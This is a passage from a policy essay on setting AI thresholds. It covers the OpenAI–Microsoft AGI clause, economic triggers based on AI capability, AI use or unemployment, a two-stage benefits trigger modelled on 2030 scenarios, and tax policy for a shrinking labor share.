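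Finally, those setting a threshold should specify which harm it is meant to prevent, because the right response depends on the harm. For hacking or biology, a company can restrict who gets the model or block dangerous requests. These measures do little about automated AI research, where the risk arises inside the company. The company would instead need better security, limits on what AI may change without human approval, or a slower pace of training.

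A threshold for AI research has to apply before a model goes on sale. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, so the most important models could be outside it for months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* makes visibility into automated AI R&D the first priority for governments. They would need regular internal figures from companies, such as how much research AI does without human help and how long each new generation of models takes to develop.

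## Setting a threshold that triggers economic policy or a contract

Crossing a safety threshold usually leads to more tests and stronger safeguards. But when a threshold triggers a payment or ends a contract, someone gains or loses money as soon as AI crosses it, so the wording has to hold up in a dispute between parties with opposite interests. The best-known attempt at such a threshold is the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which the two companies eventually dropped.

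### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". Under a clause in the companies' agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from its introduction to its end.

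| Date | Test for AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Charter: outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work" | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 agreement, reported in 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | Definition in the contract | OpenAI, with an expert panel to verify | Exclusive rights, revenue sharing and access to research methods |
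| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

The charter's definition included no measurable criterion, and until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide whether it had met the definition. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, worried about a premature declaration. The possibility of a declaration gave OpenAI leverage in negotiations, even if it never made one.

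The reported test was whether OpenAI had built systems *able* to generate $100 billion in profit. Someone would have had to forecast that profit, so the figure is less precise than it looks. Profit also measures business success rather than generality. A fully general AI might never earn $100 billion if competitors sold something similar and drove down the price.

The expert panel reduced the conflict of interest but did not settle the definition of AGI. Experts who disagree about what AGI means would still have had to answer yes or no. The companies had also made less depend on the answer. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, with or without AGI, and its access to research methods would end in 2030 at the latest. One provision used computing power, which is easy to measure. According to OpenAI, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before a declaration,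 the resulting models would be subject to computing power thresholds.

Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed these terms in February 2026 and replaced them two months later. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the clause no longer applies.

A fixed date is the simplest replacement for an AGI clause, and most contracts should use one. If a contract has to depend on AI's progress, a sliding scale leaves less money in dispute. Suppose one company pays another $10 billion a year until AI can do half of all human work. In the earlier example with three occupations, the same AI covered 52 percent of work weighted by hours and 43 percent weighted by wages, so the company would owe nothing under the first measure and $10 billion under the second. If the payment instead fell steadily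 from $10 billion at 25 percent coverage to zero at 75 percent, the company would owe $4.6 billion or $6.4 billion.

### Triggers based on capability, use and outcomes

A government can tie economic policy to what AI can do, to how much people use it, or to what happens to workers.

| Type of trigger | Example | When it fires | How people could game it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI can do 20% of tasks | Possibly years before job losses | Choose convenient tests, train a model for the test, or hold a model back | Whenever firms are slow to use AI |
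| Use | AI is involved in 3% of work | Before most job losses | Count light use as full use, or hide use | When AI mostly helps workers instead of replacing them |
| Outcome | Unemployment reaches 10% | After people lose their jobs | Difficult, because statistical agencies collect the data | Deep recessions |

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) also suggests watching financial markets for signs that AGI is near. Share prices and interest rates could move before AI can do the work, because investors act on what they expect. But markets are noisy and go through booms and busts, so they are a poor basis for starting a program that costs billions.

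A trigger based on AI use needs especially careful wording. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau surveys in which 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, or 32 percent if firms are weighted by number of employees. Yet they estimate that AI was involved in only 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026, because firms that adopt AI use it for few tasks and only some of the time. A law meant to take effect when "30 percent of the economy uses AI" might already apply if use is measured by the employee-weighted share of firms.

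Unemployment is easier to define, but it rises for many reasons. The US rate has been above 5 percent in more than half of all months since 1948. It has reached 10 percent in three periods (1982–83, 2009 and 2020), all for reasons unrelated to AI. A 10 percent trigger would have given a false alarm about once every 25 years. Serious harm can also occur without higher unemployment, because employers may cut pay instead of jobs.

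A false alarm matters more for some policies than for others. Paying extra unemployment benefits in an ordinary recession does little harm, because people who lose their jobs in a recession need income too. Rewriting the tax system for a permanent fall in labor income would do much more harm if the fall turned out to be a recession.

### A two-stage trigger in the 2030 scenarios

In the three scenarios for 2030, Korinek and colleagues have both the share of tasks AI affects and its diffusion follow S-shaped curves, which start slowly, speed up and then level off. Multiplying the two gives the share of the economy's work that involves AI:

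| Scenario | Mid-2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 2.6% | 7.5% | 17% | 30% |

A trigger based on high unemployment would fire late or never. A two-stage trigger, the author's own design, could do better. In the first stage, the government prepares benefit systems and requires better data. In the second, it pays people who have lost work.

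Preparation begins when AI is involved in 3 percent of the economy's work. Payments begin if, on a three-month average, cognitive occupations have also lost at least 3 percent of their jobs since mid-2026 and employment in other occupations has not fallen. The condition on other occupations keeps most ordinary recessions from triggering payments, because recessions usually hit construction and manufacturing hard. In the scenarios, by contrast, those other occupations gain jobs.

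| Trigger | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI affects 20% of tasks | January 2030 | January 2028 | February 2027 |
| Preparation stage: AI involved in 3% of work | January 2029 | August 2027 | February 2027 |
| Payment stage: 3% of cognitive jobs lost | Not by 2030 | Mid-2029 | Fall 2027 |
| Unemployment reaches 10% | Not by 2030 | Not by 2030 | Mid-2029 |

The dates in the last two rows are approximate because they assume that job losses and unemployment rise in proportion to AI use. They also leave out the few months agencies need to collect and publish the data.

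In the modest scenario, the government prepares but never has to pay. In the substantial scenario, it has almost two years to prepare before payments start, and the money reaches people whom a 10 percent unemployment trigger would never have helped. In the extreme scenario, payments start more than a year and a half before unemployment reaches 10 percent, but the government has only about eight months to prepare.

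Raising the preparation threshold to 5 percent would avoid the unnecessary work in the modest scenario. But in the extreme scenario, preparation would start in August 2027, at almost the same time as the payments. The lower threshold is better because preparing too soon does little harm compared with paying too late.

The payment threshold of 3 percent of US cognitive jobs is about 3 million jobs, which the monthly household survey can easily detect. AI use is much harder to measure. If a better survey put current diffusion at 20 percent instead of 10, the estimate of 1.4 percent would double to 2.8 percent, and preparation would soon begin in every scenario even though the economy had not changed. A law should therefore specify how to measure AI use as well as the threshold.

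This design could fail in a recession, a case the scenarios leave out. If a recession coincided with large-scale automation, jobs would fall in all occupations and the payment stage would not begin. The law would need a backup rule, such as extending benefits whenever unemployment passed 8 percent, whatever the cause.

### Policies to attach to a trigger

AI companies have proposed policies that depend on how badly workers are affected. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework for the United States with unemployment as its main trigger:

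| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, insurance against lower pay in a new job, training grants, tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for hard-hit industries, payments for basic needs, rules that slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, and possibly a basic income or a public wealth fund |

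The 5 percent tier describes a normal economy, so Anthropic wants those policies to start now. It also recommends watching wages, underemployment, labor force participation and the labor share, because people can keep their jobs while their pay and job security get worse.

The 10 percent tier is probably too late for rules that slow displacement. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, summarizes work with the economist Joseph Stiglitz on steering, or pushing technology toward uses that raise the incomes of low earners. Steering is worthwhile when redistributing money is costly, but it becomes less effective as labor's role in the economy shrinks. In the extreme scenario, the labor share would already have fallen from 60 to about 48 percent by the time unemployment reached 10 percent, so any steering should start in the preparation stage. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in delaying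 limits on AI use.

Korinek argues that governments should respond to job losses with spending and taxes instead of relying on central banks. An interest rate cut affects the whole economy, including fast-growing industries, and cannot direct income to displaced office workers.

The United States already has an automatic trigger for extending unemployment benefits. Under the Extended Benefits program, created in 1970, the basic rule gives people in a state extra weeks of payments when the share of covered workers claiming benefits averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and is at least 120 percent of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. Anthropic points out that the program's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

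Comparing unemployment with previous years would be a particular problem if AI reduced employment permanently. If a state's unemployment rate rose to 5.5 percent and stayed there, it would eventually equal its past average, and the extra payments would stop even though unemployment had not fallen. States can adopt alternative triggers, but a law designed for AI should compare unemployment with a fixed period, such as 2025.

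OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, also suggests cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". The summary doesn't specify the thresholds. According to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), many of the company's ideas would become politically possible only if the disruption were severe enough to reshape US political coalitions. A legislature that waits for a crisis has to win a majority and set up a payment system at the same time, which is a good reason to pass the rules in advance.

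"AI-driven" job loss is a difficult condition to put in a law. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compares OpenAI's proposed help for "industry-specific displacement" with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a former US program that limited help to workers who could show they had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Proving that AI caused a layoff would be at least as hard. For example, an accountant might lose a job because a client went bankrupt after its competitor adopted AI. It is better to use data on AI to decide when a program starts, then pay everyone who meets ordinary rules on job loss.

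Better data would still help a government decide when to start. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require major companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they laid off, hired, retrained or chose not to replace because of AI. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause.

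Both approaches depend on employers' own explanations. A firm might blame AI to impress investors, or deny AI's role to avoid bad publicity. Anthropic proposes requiring AI developers and firms to report things that outsiders can check more easily, such as how often and how intensively workers use AI. Governments could then compare employment at firms that use AI heavily with employment at other firms, without asking anyone why a job disappeared. Data on jobs left unfilled would also be useful, since the evidence so far suggests that AI affects hiring before it causes layoffs.

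### Taxes when labor income shrinks

A fall in the labor share affects how governments raise money as well as how much help people need. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2025) argue that in the first of two stages, when AI displaces workers, consumption taxes can replace much of the revenue from wage taxes, because people still spend money from investments or the government.

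Later, autonomous AI systems might produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources themselves. Taxes on human consumption could then raise too little revenue, because it would be too small a part of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting a resource that grows. Suppose AI systems worth $100 billion grow 20 percent a year. Without a tax, they would be worth $619 billion after ten years. If the government took 5 percent of their value each year, they would be worth $371 billion. The best tax rate depends on how strongly people prefer money now over more money later.

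Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *The future of tax policy* that some reforms make sense now but others would be counterproductive until AI is much more autonomous. They also distinguish AI services sold to final users from AI that firms use as productive capital. A tax on tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure usage, would fall on both, so it could discourage a drug company from using AI in research as much as it discourages a person from using a chatbot for entertainment. Brookings lists token taxes among the ideas now under discussion, along with public wealth funds.

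Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, objects to changing the tax base on the assumption that labor income will decline. This is a reasonable objection to acting on a forecast, but not to a rule that changes taxes only if the decline happens. In the 2030 scenarios, a rule triggered when the labor share falls from its starting level of 60 percent to 57 percent would take effect around fall 2027 in the extreme scenario and mid-2029 in the substantial one. It would not take effect by 2030 in the modest scenario.

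The rule should also limit how long the fall can take. The US labor share dropped by a little over four points in the four decades after 1980, so a slow decline unrelated to AI could eventually meet a three-point threshold. Requiring the fall to happen within five years would exclude such a slow decline.

A falling labor share doesn't necessarily reduce tax revenue. Suppose the government takes 25 percent of labor income and 15 percent of capital income. Without AI, it collects 21 percent of GDP. In the extreme scenario, it collects only 19.5 percent, but GDP is so much larger that revenue is 23 percent higher. The extra money would cover about two fifths of the cost of compensating cognitive workers. The tax rates are invented, but the example shows that the government could collect more than it would without AI and still be unable to compensate these workers fully.

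### Whether to act before workers are affected

The best argument against triggers based on capability is that AI's capabilities are a poor predictor of how quickly the economy will change. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls AI transformative and expects its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argues that human and organizational change, more than capability, will determine how quickly it has effects. The paper also describes a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, so a trigger based on benchmark scores could fire long before AI can do the open-ended parts of a job.

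Korinek and colleagues' model supports part of this argument, since even AI that affects half of all tasks displaces little work if the other inputs stay at their modest values. A capability trigger would then fire even though few people needed help. But organizations may change faster than they used to. The model's 2030 diffusion values assume slower adoption than leading language models have had recently, partly because earlier technologies spread much more slowly. If adoption kept its recent pace, diffusion would exceed its level in all three scenarios.

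The reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that governments also change slowly. Many US states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems. During the pandemic, these systems took months to deliver emergency benefits and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52 percent of the world's population has any social protection. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that governments created the welfare state and the modern income tax in response to major economic shifts, sometimes belatedly.

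Kapoor and colleagues want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks, so they have no reason to oppose early preparation. Their argument is mainly a reason not to use capability to trigger large payments or restrictions. For those who accept the argument, AI use is a better trigger because it reflects how far organizations have already changed.

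Some policies have to start early to work. Anthropic wants to open investment accounts before job displacement is visible because returns build up over time. At 6.5 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,500 in 20 years but to about $1,200 in three. Such accounts could help young people who lose work in the 2040s, but not an accountant who loses a job in 2029. Anthropic acknowledges this and pairs the accounts with income support.

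Modern benefit systems would be useful in all three scenarios and in an ordinary recession. In the extreme scenario, payments are due in fall 2027, so a state that needs two years to replace its computers would have had to start in fall 2025. A trigger written now would come too late to meet that schedule, so states should begin this work without waiting for one.
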